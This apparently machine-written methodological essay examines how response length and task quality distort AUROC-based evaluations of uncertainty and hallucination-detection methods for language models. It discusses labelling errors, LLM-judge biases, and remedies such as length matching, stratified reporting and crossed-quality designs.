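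One of the examples in *The Illusion of Progress* asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model answers in a sentence of twelve words that ends with that year. All of the reference is in the answer, but only one-twelfth of the answer is in the reference, so F1 is 0.15. The study follows earlier work in labelling anything below 0.3 as wrong. In general, if an answer of n words contains a reference of r words in full, then

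$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{n + r},$$

which drops below 0.3 once the answer is more than about 5.7 times as long as the reference. For a one-word reference, any correct answer of six words or more is labelled wrong.

If labelling errors also depend on length, a method that depends on length can score well by predicting those errors. For example, suppose a short and a long answer are correct, and another short and long answer are wrong. Length doesn't predict correctness here, so a length-only baseline has an AUROC of 0.5. Mislabelling the long correct answer as wrong raises the baseline's AUROC to 0.83. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, call this a mutual bias and show that it differs from ordinary label noise, which pulls every AUROC towards 0.5 but, with enough data, leaves the ranking of methods intact. Label errors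 that correlate with the scores can change the ranking, because they favour some methods over others.

The effect can be very large. Mistral answered questions from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, without worked examples in the prompt. ROUGE-L labelled 7.8% of its answers correct, while a language-model judge labelled 39.0% correct. The length-only baseline had an AUROC of 0.934 under the ROUGE-L labels and 0.634 under the judge's. *The Illusion of Progress* also reports an experiment that duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding new content. On NQ-Open, AUROC under ROUGE-L rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

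IFEval's programs avoid this problem. A program that counts placeholders returns the same result whether the rest of the résumé is long or short. But even when the labels are accurate, wrong responses can still be longer or shorter than correct ones.

### Is length still a signal under better labels?

Two of these studies seem to disagree about whether length remains a strong signal when a language model judges the answers. Santilli and colleagues report that length baselines compete with uncertainty-estimation methods when correctness labels are based on word overlap or text embeddings, but rank last when the labels come from a language-model judge. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that length remains a strong signal under judge labels. Its average AUROCs over three datasets are shown below, where "few-shot" means the prompt contained five worked examples.

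| Model and prompt | Length only, ROUGE-L labels | Length only, judge labels | Perplexity, judge labels | Semantic entropy, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.725 | 0.760 |
| Llama, few-shot | 0.692 | 0.671 | 0.784 | 0.773 |
| Mistral, no examples | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.570 | 0.712 |
| Mistral, few-shot | 0.865 | 0.693 | 0.635 | 0.732 |

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a baseline can rank last and still have an AUROC of 0.64. In the table, length scores below perplexity and semantic entropy on Llama, which fits Santilli and colleagues' ranking, but above perplexity on Mistral. Santilli and colleagues also compared length with linear probes trained on labelled answers, which are stronger competitors than the label-free methods in *The Illusion of Progress*.

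The experiments also used different prompts, which could change how much an answer's length reveals about its correctness. Santilli and colleagues asked four models, including the same version of Mistral, for "a single brief but complete sentence", which brings correct and wrong answers to a similar length. *The Illusion of Progress* asked for answers "as briefly as possible", but the models often did not follow this instruction, and some of Mistral's few-shot answers ran to more than 100 tokens. When the right answer is one or two words, a long answer may mean that the model is hedging or has strayed from the question.

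The two studies' data overlap only partly. Both used NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, but SQuAD's questions refer to a passage, which Santilli and colleagues supplied and *The Illusion of Progress* did not. Santilli and colleagues also used SimpleQA and averaged over all combinations of model and dataset, so a strong length signal in one combination could disappear in the average.

The two studies also used different models as judges, Qwen2.5-72B in one and GPT-4o mini in the other. Santilli and colleagues compared labelling methods with human verdicts on 450 randomly sampled answers, and the LLM judges agreed with people most closely. The human check in *The Illusion of Progress* covered 200 answers selected to include conflicts between ROUGE-L and the judge. In that sample, people accepted about a quarter of the answers that the judge had called hallucinations. If those were mostly long answers,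 some of the remaining length signal comes from the judge rather than from the models' errors.

*The Illusion of Progress* also counts a refusal to answer as a hallucination, and "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than "Paris". In the few-shot setting, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, about 27% of the answers counted as wrong. If every refusal were longer than every correct answer, the weighted-average rule for AUROC would give the other errors a length-only AUROC of only 0.57, compared with the reported 0.686 for all errors. Refusals could explain most of the length signal for Llama on this dataset. They can't explain it for Mistral on TriviaQA, where it refused only 11 questions in the same setting and had its highest length-only AUROC, 0.729.

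The prompts seem the most likely source of the rest, although neither study tested this. Both studies used Mistral, NQ-Open and TriviaQA, so running each prompt with both judges on those two datasets would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the judge. For now, the safe conclusion is that judge labels greatly reduce the length signal but don't always remove it.

### Longer responses with more errors

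Length and errors can also be strongly related when people assign the labels. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 uncertainty methods on four datasets, including RAGTruth, where human annotators marked every passage in a response that the supplied documents contradict or don't support. A response counts as wrong if it contains at least one marked passage. For Llama-2-13B, the share of wrong responses rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of responses to 0.85 in the longest, and token count alone predicted which responses were wrong with an AUROC of 0.75.

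Nearly all of that AUROC comes from differences in error rate between the fifths. If the error rate rises evenly across them from 0.27 to 0.85, knowing only which fifth a response belongs to gives an AUROC of about 0.74. Within the fifths, Agnimo and colleagues found that token count had a mean AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57.

They then calculated the AUROC of several real methods within each fifth. On Mistral, sequence probability stayed between 0.64 and 0.75, so it detected something other than length. On both Llama models, it was near or below chance. AttentionScore, a method based on the model's attention weights, ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 on Llama-2-13B and improved with length, but it showed no such trend on Mistral. Agnimo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't consistently depend on length and that length alone doesn't explain the performance of all of them.

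The results for Llama-2-13B look much like a length effect. Sequence probability has an overall AUROC of 0.63, but it barely separates correct from wrong responses of similar length. Perplexity has an overall AUROC of 0.35. We would expect both results if longer responses are wrong more often and get higher uncertainty scores from sequence probability but lower ones from perplexity. A reader who saw only the overall figures might conclude that sequence probability detects hallucinations and that perplexity tends to score them as less uncertain than correct responses.

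RAGTruth combines summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data. If one of these tasks calls for longer responses and also produces more errors, length predicts errors partly because it indicates the task. The same happens when a test set pools responses from several models and some are both wordier and less accurate than others.

### Length in natural and Controlled responses

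Heo and colleagues found that wrong natural responses to IFEval prompts were longer on average than correct ones, but that the direction reversed for some types of instruction. The direction should depend on the instruction. An instruction to use no commas can be broken in any sentence, so longer responses are more likely to fail. If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing a comma, a five-sentence response fails 23% of the time and a fifteen-sentence response fails 54% of the time. An instruction to include five placeholders in a résumé is easier to follow when the résumé is longer, because there is more room for them.

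Length can have opposite effects for different types of instruction, and these can cancel out in the pooled data. If the length-only AUROC is 0.7 for one type and 0.3 for another, the overall AUROC may be close to 0.5 even though length is informative for both. A linear probe could still learn to combine length with signs of the instruction type, so a benchmark should report the length-only baseline for each type as well as overall.

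The Controlled set was meant to avoid length differences, but its correct responses average 216 tokens, while the two kinds of wrong response average 236 and 235. GPT-4's rewrites usually added text, so the shorter wrong résumé is not typical. The effect of a gap of about 20 tokens depends on how widely lengths vary. If lengths followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, length alone would give an AUROC of about 0.56. With a standard deviation of 50, it would give 0.61. Many of the methods' results on natural responses are in this range, so the gap can't be ignored.

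Response lengths are much less balanced within individual types of instruction. When the instruction requires a particular language, the correct responses average 91 tokens and the subtly off-target ones 145. When it concerns letter case, such as writing everything in capitals, the correct responses average 230 tokens and the fully wrong ones 291. If response lengths had a standard deviation of 100 tokens, these gaps alone would give AUROCs of about 0.65 and 0.67. With a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the AUROCs would be about 0.78 and 0.81.

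The language figures come from only 41 responses, so another sample might well show a smaller gap. The gap still matters for tests on this set, because every method is scored on these responses. Training a probe on token count alone would show how much of the probes' high AUROC on language errors could come from length.

The overall length gap is almost the same in both Controlled conditions, so length is unlikely to explain much of a method's drop from Controlled-Easy to Controlled-Hard. Length is more likely to distort comparisons between methods. Longer wrong responses raise the AUROC of sequence probability, but they lower the AUROC of perplexity if perplexity falls with length, as it did in Vashurin and colleagues' data.

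### Remedies

The designer can specify a target length for each constructed response and discard attempts that miss it by more than, say, 5%. This keeps the set large and balances length within each pair, but it works only if the generator can change the length without changing anything else. A model may pad the text to add 20 tokens or drop a useful detail to cut 20, so a difference in length becomes a difference in task quality. A hard cap on generation is a cruder method. In another of Agnimo and colleagues' datasets, 99.45% of Llama-2-13B's responses reached the 256-token cap. Token count had an AUROC of 0.50 there, as intended, but a response cut off at the cap can't meet an instruction about how it should end.

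**Matching within length bins.** This works for natural responses too. The tester sorts all responses into ranges of length and keeps equal numbers of correct and wrong responses in each. Suppose a model has written 100 of each kind:

| Length | Correct | Wrong | Kept of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 150 tokens | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 150 to 300 tokens | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| Over 300 tokens | 15 | 50 | 15 |
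| Total | 100 | 100 | 65 |

Before matching, a response's length bin alone predicts whether it is correct with an AUROC of 0.715. Matching lowers this to exactly 0.5 but discards 70 of the 200 responses. It removes wrong responses disproportionately from the longest bin, whose share of them falls from half to 23%. The matched set is therefore a weaker test of how well a method detects errors in long texts, where this model makes most of its errors.

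Matching assumes that lengths within a bin are similar. If correct responses in the top bin averaged 330 tokens and wrong ones 450, the length-only AUROC would still be above 0.5 after matching. Narrower bins reduce this difference but leave more responses unmatched. Matching isn't feasible for the Controlled set's language errors, because 41 responses are too few to spread over several bins.

**Stratified reporting** keeps every response and calculates AUROC separately in each length bin, as Agnimo and colleagues did. In the example, each of the 200 responses is compared only with others in its bin, which leaves 2,800 of the 10,000 possible pairs. Testers can then see whether a method works only on short responses, but each estimate rests on less data. In a bin with 15 correct and 50 wrong responses, an AUROC near chance has a standard error of about 0.09, compared with 0.04 for the full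 set.

**Regressing length out.** Vashurin and colleagues correct the scores rather than the test set. They fit a line to uncertainty u as a function of length |y| and subtract its prediction from each score:

$$u^{\text{deb}}(y) = u(y) - (\alpha |y| + \beta).$$

Suppose the fitted line is 0.5|y| + 5. A 100-token response with an uncertainty of 60 is 5 above the line, and a 200-token response with an uncertainty of 95 is 10 below it. The longer response therefore has the higher raw score but the lower corrected score. This correction keeps every response, and fitting the line requires no labels. Vashurin and colleagues report consistent improvements over the original methods, including those that already average over tokens.

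The correction assumes that the relation is a straight line and that the same line applies to new responses. It can also remove part of a method's real ability. Suppose a method's score is higher by c for wrong responses and doesn't otherwise depend on length, while wrong responses happen to be longer by g tokens on average. The fitted line will slope upwards because of the errors, and subtracting it shrinks the gap between the average scores of wrong and correct responses to

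$$c \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + g^2\,p(1-p)},$$

where p is the share of wrong responses and σ the standard deviation of length among responses of the same kind. With equal numbers of correct and wrong responses, σ = 100 and g = 60, 92% of the gap remains. With g = 200, only half does. A benchmark has labels, so its designer can avoid this loss by fitting the line on correct responses alone.

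A benchmark can report how well response length alone predicts errors, alongside each method's score. This takes almost no extra work and discards no data, but it only reveals a problem and doesn't correct it. If a method has an AUROC of 0.65 and token count has 0.64, the method may still be detecting something other than length, but these scores don't establish that. Agnimo and colleagues make the comparison more precise by calculating both AUROCs on the same 1,000 resampled sets of responses and giving an interval for the difference.

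Length can predict whether a response is correct even when token count alone has an AUROC near 0.5. For example, if wrong responses are either very short or very long, a more flexible classifier could use length to separate them from correct ones. A fairer baseline for trained probes is a small classifier that receives the length and instruction type and is trained on the same data as the probes.

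For a constructed set, the best approach is probably to generate responses to a target length and then report the baseline for each type of instruction. For natural responses, reporting stratified results next to the overall AUROC loses the least information, if the bins are large enough. Matching is more useful when the benchmark must be a single set that others can use without further corrections.

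### When length is a legitimate signal

Some prompts specify a length. If a prompt asks for at least 400 words and the response has 250, the short length is the error, so matching correct and incorrect responses on length would leave almost nothing to detect. A better design uses prompts that make the same length right in some cases and wrong in others. For example, a 300-word text is correct for "at least 200" and "at most 400", but wrong for "at least 400" and "at most 200". When the text is paired with all four prompts, token count has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while a method that compares the length with the requirement can still get every case right.

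In other tasks, length is a sign of difficulty. Vashurin and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics problems fell as solutions got longer, presumably because harder problems need more steps. The quality of summaries rose slightly with length, while the quality of translations hardly depended on it. For translation, they therefore remove the whole length trend from the uncertainty score. For the other two tasks, they also use labelled examples to fit a second line that predicts quality from length, and subtract the predicted quality from the corrected uncertainty. A response whose length suggests low quality then gets a higher uncertainty. This works only if uncertainty and quality are on comparable scales, because a log-probability that varies by tens of units would swamp an accuracy between 0 and 1.

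More text also means more opportunities for error. In RAGTruth, a constant rate of errors per token could by itself produce the rise from 0.27 to 0.85 if the longest responses were about six times as long as the shortest. Someone deciding which documents to check would be right to start with the long ones. But the strength of the link between length and error depends on how an error is defined. Of Llama-2-13B's 1,959 responses, 1,110 contain at least one marked passage, but such passages make up 10% or more of the tokens in only 479. The 10% threshold doesn't automatically count against longer responses in the way that counting any marked passage does.

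Benchmarks also differ in whether they count a refusal as correct. Agnimo and colleagues also asked models about things that don't exist, where the correct response is to say so. Token count had an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama-2-13B, presumably because rejecting the question takes fewer words than inventing a description. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as errors, and they are longer than the usual correct answer. Longer responses are more often wrong in both cases, but a rule learned from one dataset could misjudge the refusals in the other.

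Whether to remove a length difference therefore depends on whether it would also exist where the method will be used. In the Controlled set, the difference comes from how GPT-4 rewrites text. There is no reason to expect the same difference in a user's model, so removing it loses nothing useful. In natural responses, the difference may be real and useful. The overall AUROC then shows how well a method would work in practice, and the AUROC among responses of similar length shows how much it adds to counting tokens. The second figure also helps show whether a method justifies its extra computation, since counting tokens requires no extra responses, while semantic entropy in *The Illusion of Progress* required ten per question.

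## How can task quality be separated from the error under test?

Task quality can distort a test much as response length can, but there is no equivalent of a token count for measuring it. Heo and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for a brief summary about the solar system and forbids planet names. The response "Objects in space around a star" follows the instruction but contains almost no information. The response "a central star surrounded by various celestial bodies, including Earth and Mars" is more informative but breaks the instruction. The first counts as correct and the second as wrong, so a method that reacts to quality would rank them in the wrong order.

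The same gap affects IFEval when it is used to test ability. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that IFEval scores can overstate how well a model follows instructions when nobody checks whether the content of its responses is adequate.

### Quality and obedience in one model's scores

Heo and colleagues sorted responses into four groups, by whether they followed the instruction and by whether GPT-4 rated their task quality high or low. They then averaged LLaMA-2-7B's verbalized confidence within each group.

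| | High quality | Low quality | Effect of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the instruction | 7.53 | 7.00 | 0.53 |
| Breaks the instruction | 7.42 | 6.64 | 0.78 |
| Effect of obedience | 0.11 | 0.36 | |

Quality affects the score more than obedience does in every comparison. Poor responses that obey average 7.00, below the 7.42 average for good responses that don't. This is the same reversal as in the solar-system case, on a larger scale.

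The overall result therefore depends on how quality is distributed among correct and wrong responses. Suppose 40% of the correct responses and 80% of the wrong ones are high quality. With the averages in the table, correct responses would score 7.21 overall and wrong ones 7.26, even though correct responses score higher at both quality levels. If the two shares were swapped, correct responses would lead by 0.47, more than they do at either level. Both patterns could occur in practice. Banning planet names makes a good summary harder to write, so following the instruction can lower quality, but a weak model may both write badly and miss instructions.

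It is unclear how precise these averages are, because Heo and colleagues print a ± value for each one without explaining it. If the individual scores are integers, as the prompt requires, this value can't be their standard deviation, since integers averaging 6.64 have a standard deviation of at least 0.48 and the printed value is 0.33. The effect of quality is more credible because it is large in both rows. The obedience gap of 0.11 could easily be noise. Even if it is real, it barely separates correct responses from wrong ones. If all the high-quality responses scored 7 or 8, the averages would imply that 53% of the correct ones and 42% of the wrong ones scored 8, for an AUROC of about 0.56.

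### What the prompt asks for

The verbalized-confidence prompt is about overall performance, so we can't tell from the four averages whether LLaMA-2-7B confuses task quality with instruction-following or simply answers the question it was given. The prompt is almost word for word one that Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) used in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* to have language models grade responses.

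Zeng and colleagues' results give some idea of how much the grading prompt's wording matters. Their benchmark, LLMBar, contains 419 pairs of responses in which one follows the instruction and the other departs from it. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong response often has a more polished tone or a better format. When GPT-4 graded each response separately with the overall-performance prompt, it scored the correct response higher in 74.0% of adversarial pairs, with ties counted as half. Zeng and colleagues then added rules to the prompt, chiefly to consider first whether the response carries out the instruction. The figure rose to 80.8% across all adversarial pairs, and from 63.8% to 78.0% in the largest group of them.

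Weaker models gained less from the same rules. In direct comparisons of the two responses, LLaMA-2-70B improved from 32.6% to 37.1% on the adversarial pairs, and ChatGPT fell from 32.0% to 30.6%. Better wording might therefore do little for LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller relative of LLaMA-2-70B. Repeating the four-group comparison with a prompt that asks only whether the response follows the instruction would test this directly. Heo and colleagues' p(true) prompt nearly does so, although it also opens by describing the task as "evaluating the quality of the outputs". However, they report the four groups only for verbalized confidence.

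### Keeping only high-quality responses

Heo and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the task quality of every response from 0 to 9 and kept only those rated above 8, in both the Controlled and the Realistic versions. Since the ratings are integers, only responses rated 9 remained. This filter should prevent a method from scoring well just by detecting bad writing.

If a judge sees the instruction that a response broke, it might lower the task-quality score for that reason, and the filter would then remove responses because they contain the error under test. Heo and colleagues avoided this by showing GPT-4 the task without the instruction. But this creates the opposite risk, because a response that follows the instruction can look flawed to a judge that hasn't seen it. A summary of the solar system that mentions no planets seems incomplete, and a letter written entirely in capitals seems odd.

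The make-up of the Controlled set fits this concern. After filtering, 40 correct and 56 fully wrong responses remain for instructions about punctuation, and 61 correct and 78 fully wrong responses remain for those about letter case. These are the instructions that make a text look strangest when followed. Across all types, the numbers are proportionally much closer, at 578 and 609 (a response to several instructions counts once for each). Heo and colleagues don't report the numbers before filtering, so the imbalance could have arisen earlier. An alternative would be to show the judge the instruction and tell it to disregard compliance, but the judge may not manage to do so.

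The filter also changes what the test measures. It leaves only polished errors, and in the table above, LLaMA-2-7B's confidence separated obedient from disobedient responses least well when quality was high (0.11, compared with 0.36). For this model and method, the filter probably makes the test harder than one on unselected responses. It may also discard most of the responses that users of these models would encounter. The Realistic version has 714 responses from five models. If each model answered all 541 prompts, the benchmark kept about a quarter of the responses, though other selection steps may have contributed.

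### Biases of the quality judge

A filter's reliability depends on the ratings it uses. *Judging the Judges*, by Soumik (2026), measured how formatting affects the verdicts of five language models from 2024 and 2025 when the content is identical. The models compared a markdown version, with headings, lists and bold type, to one in plain prose. The bias score was the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so an unbiased judge would score 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at 0.10.

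A preference for markdown could reflect a real gain in readability. To check, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four models with a strong preference. With 30 pairs, the human average has a standard error of about 9 points, so the gap is convincing for the model at 97% but less so for the one at 73%.

This bias would matter most for instructions about format. If a prompt asks for headings or bullet points, a correct response has them and a wrong one may not. A judge biased toward markdown would then rate the correct response higher even without seeing the instruction, and the filter would remove more of the wrong responses. For format instructions, the Controlled set has 127 correct responses and 111 fully wrong ones, the reverse of the pattern for punctuation and letter case. A bias toward markdown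 would produce this difference, but again the counts before filtering are missing.

Other biases are less likely to affect correct and wrong responses differently. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that language-model judges favour their own outputs. GPT-4 wrote and rated all the responses in the Controlled set, so this bias would inflate the ratings of both correct and wrong responses. The filter would mainly let through more mediocre text than intended. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes a preference for elaborate answers even when the extra detail is unnecessary, which would make length and judged quality hard to control separately.

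### Crossing quality with correctness

A designer can instead keep the variation in quality and write both correct and wrong responses at each quality level. In the solar-system example, replacing "Earth and Mars" with "asteroids and comets" makes the informative response follow the instruction, and changing the vague response to "Objects like Mars around a star" makes it violate the instruction. With the originals, the edited versions give one response for each of the four groups, and the edits don't change the word counts.

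*RM-Bench* by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) applies this kind of design to style. It tests reward models, which score responses so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones. For each of 1,327 prompts, it has a correct and a wrong response, each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with markdown. Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues call a comparison easy if the correct response has the richer style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong response has the richer style.

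| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

A model that ignored style would have the same accuracy in all three columns. Skywork's model, the best overall, loses 42 points between easy and hard and ends up below the 50% expected from guessing. SOLAR has the opposite tendency and does better when the wrong response is more elaborate. A test with matched styles would rank Skywork ahead of SOLAR without showing either tendency. Researchers still use the benchmark to measure such biases. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), for example, does so in work on correcting them.

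The same breakdown shows how the mix of quality levels affects AUROC. Let α be the share of correct responses that are of high quality and β the share of wrong ones. Write A_HL for the AUROC when high-quality correct responses are compared with low-quality wrong ones, and likewise for the other combinations. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \alpha\beta A_{HH} + \alpha(1-\beta)A_{HL} + (1-\alpha)\beta A_{LH} + (1-\alpha)(1-\beta)A_{LL}.$$

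Suppose an uncertainty method were about as sensitive to quality as Skywork's model is to style, with an AUROC of 0.75 when the correct and wrong responses are of equal quality, 0.89 when the correct response is better and 0.47 when the wrong response is better. If 80% of correct responses and 40% of wrong ones were of high quality, its overall AUROC would be 0.79. If those shares were reversed, it would be 0.63. The filter gives only A_HH, the AUROC when both responses are of high quality, whereas a crossed design gives the AUROC for all four combinations of quality.

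Crossing doesn't guarantee that everything else is equal. In RM-Bench's chat questions, the detailed wrong responses average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so the responses differ in length even in the normal comparisons. The concise versions are also summaries of the detailed ones, so they can leave out the error that made a response wrong.

LLMBar's adversarial pairs reverse the usual link between polish and correctness, so a judge that always chose the plainer response would do very well. A score below chance is therefore more informative than a high one. LLaMA-2-70B chose correctly in 77.0% of the natural pairs but only 32.6% of the adversarial ones. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) also found scores below chance on the adversarial pairs for models trained specifically as judges. But these pairs exaggerate the problem, because Zeng and colleagues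 discarded candidates that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right.

A smaller experiment by Zeng and colleagues comes closest to IFEval. They took existing pairs of responses and added a requirement that only the plainer response happened to meet, such as exactly 23 words or no letter "f". They stated in the prompt that quality could be sacrificed. On these 89 pairs, GPT-4 chose correctly 46.6% of the time and LLaMA-2-70B 21.3%, even with the rules that put the instruction first. A judge that failed to check the requirement and had no other preference would score 50%. LLaMA-2-70B's result suggests that it mostly chose the better-looking text. GPT-4's result is harder to interpret because it may have detected some violations and chosen the more polished response in other cases.

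### Minimal edits, matching and human ratings

Minimal edits hold quality constant without any judge. One of Liu and colleagues' examples changes a single word in an explanation of Schrödinger's cat, from "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes it false. A reward model gave the two versions 4.48 and 4.47. Adding a clause about quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score to 4.66. The error barely affected the score, and the added text outweighed it. But small edits work only for errors confined to one place, and failing to follow an instruction to answer in German or write in capitals affects the whole text.

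For responses that nobody can edit, the tester can match on quality ratings as on length. This preserves a range of quality but relies on the ratings being accurate. Suppose a share r of the variation in ratings within each class reflects real differences in quality and the rest is noise. If correct and wrong responses differ in true average quality by d, then responses with the same rating still differ on average by

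$$(1 - r)\,d,$$

assuming bell-shaped distributions with equal spread. With r = 0.7 and a true difference of one point, matching leaves 0.3 points. The same applies to a filter that keeps only responses rated 9, because those from the weaker class are more likely to owe their 9 to a lucky rating.

Human ratings don't automatically solve this problem. Zeng and colleagues report that two experts agreed on 94% of a sample of LLMBar pairs when asked which response better followed the instruction. For general preferences, they cite agreement of 63% and 66% in two other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. People therefore seem to agree far more on whether a response follows instructions than on its quality, and the tester needs them to rate quality. Averaging several people's ratings helps. If a single rating has r = 0.5, the average of four independent ones has r = 0.8. But biases that raters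 share don't average out, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites a study in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as language models.

For constructed responses, the best design is probably to include both correct and incorrect responses at each quality level, using minimal edits wherever the instruction allows. For natural responses, a tester can keep all of them and report AUROC both overall and at each quality level. Filtering out low-quality responses would remove the confound, but it would also remove a warning sign that may be useful in practice.

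## What do uncertainty methods score on controlled and on natural responses?

Heo and colleagues had four open models score the same responses in each of three conditions. Controlled-Easy compares correct responses with fully wrong ones, Controlled-Hard compares correct responses with subtly off-target ones, and Realistic compares correct and wrong natural responses. The two LLaMA-2 models date from 2023, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Phi-3-mini from 2024, so the AUROCs are weak evidence of what current models can do. They do show how much a method's score depends on the test set.

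| Set | Model | Probe | Verbalized | Normalized p(true) | p(true) | Perplexity | Token entropy | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled-Easy | LLaMA-2-13B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| | Phi-3-mini | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
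| | *Mean* | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Controlled-Hard | LLaMA-2-13B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| | Phi-3-mini | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| | *Mean* | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
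| Realistic | LLaMA-2-13B | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| | Phi-3-mini | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| | *Mean* | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

### How the ranking changes

Linear probes are clearly the best method on Controlled-Easy, with a mean of 0.76, followed by verbalized confidence at 0.67. Both lose most of their advantage on Controlled-Hard, where the errors are subtle. The probes fall to 0.55 and verbalized confidence to 0.54. Perplexity drops only from 0.60 to 0.56, leaving it level with normalized p(true) at the top. The top four methods on Controlled-Hard are within about 0.02 of each other, so their order means little.

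The order changes again on natural responses. Sequence probability has the lowest mean on Controlled-Easy but the second highest on Realistic, where perplexity drops to last place. Verbalized confidence scores 0.21 higher than sequence probability on Controlled-Easy but 0.12 lower on Realistic, so a researcher choosing between them would pick a different method depending on the benchmark.

Normalizing p(true) also raises its score on Controlled-Easy by 0.09 to 0.18, which suggests that the probability assigned to tokens other than the two options varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the response. Anyone who tested only plain p(true) would have concluded that these models can't recognize even blatant failures with this method.

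The perplexity and sequence-probability results on Controlled-Easy are hard to reconcile. Correct responses are about 20 tokens shorter on average than wrong ones, and perplexity favours them, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.62. Sequence probability should also favour responses that are shorter and more probable per token, but it favours the wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.48. A few very long wrong responses could be raising the average while most are shorter than the correct ones, or the sequence-probability scale could be reversed. Reversing it would give AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.58, still below the results on Realistic, so the main contrast does not depend on which explanation is right.

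### How precise the figures are

Whether a difference of 0.03 or 0.05 means anything depends on the number of responses. A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil gives the standard error of an AUROC of A, calculated from n₊ correct and n₋ wrong responses:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_{+}-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_{-}-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_{+}\,n_{-}}},$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

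Q₁ estimates the probability that two randomly chosen correct responses both outrank the same wrong one, and Q₂ the probability that one correct response outranks two wrong ones. The formula includes them because the pairs that AUROC counts are not independent. For example, a single wrong response with unusually high confidence ranks above many correct ones, so many pairs are misordered.

Controlled-Hard has 429 correct and 381 wrong responses. With that many responses, an AUROC of 0.55 has a standard error of 0.02 and a 95% interval from about 0.51 to 0.59. Realistic has 369 correct and 345 wrong responses, and the standard error for an AUROC near 0.5 is also about 0.02. The difference in AUROC between the two sets has a standard error of about 0.03, so it needs to be around 0.06 before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

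These are approximations because the formula treats responses as independent, but both sets contain several responses to the same prompt. Resampling whole prompts would give better intervals. The formula usually understates the precision of comparisons between two methods on the same set, because an unusually difficult sample tends to lower both scores.

The probes' scores have larger errors because Heo and colleagues tested them on only 30% of each set. The formula gives an error of about 0.03 on Controlled-Easy and just under 0.04 on the other two sets. For every model, the probes' scores fall by between 0.19 and 0.26 from Controlled-Easy to Controlled-Hard, far more than this noise could produce. It is much less clear whether any of the probes beats chance on Controlled-Hard.

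Results for single types of instruction can be almost pure noise. Realistic contains 12 responses to instructions about language, 7 correct and 5 wrong, which leaves about four for testing. The probes' AUROCs on them range from 0.33 to 1.00. If the four split three to one, there are only three pairs to compare, so without ties AUROC can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.00, and random scores would produce 1.00 one time in four. The standard error formula gives zero for any AUROC of 1, so it doesn't reflect this uncertainty.

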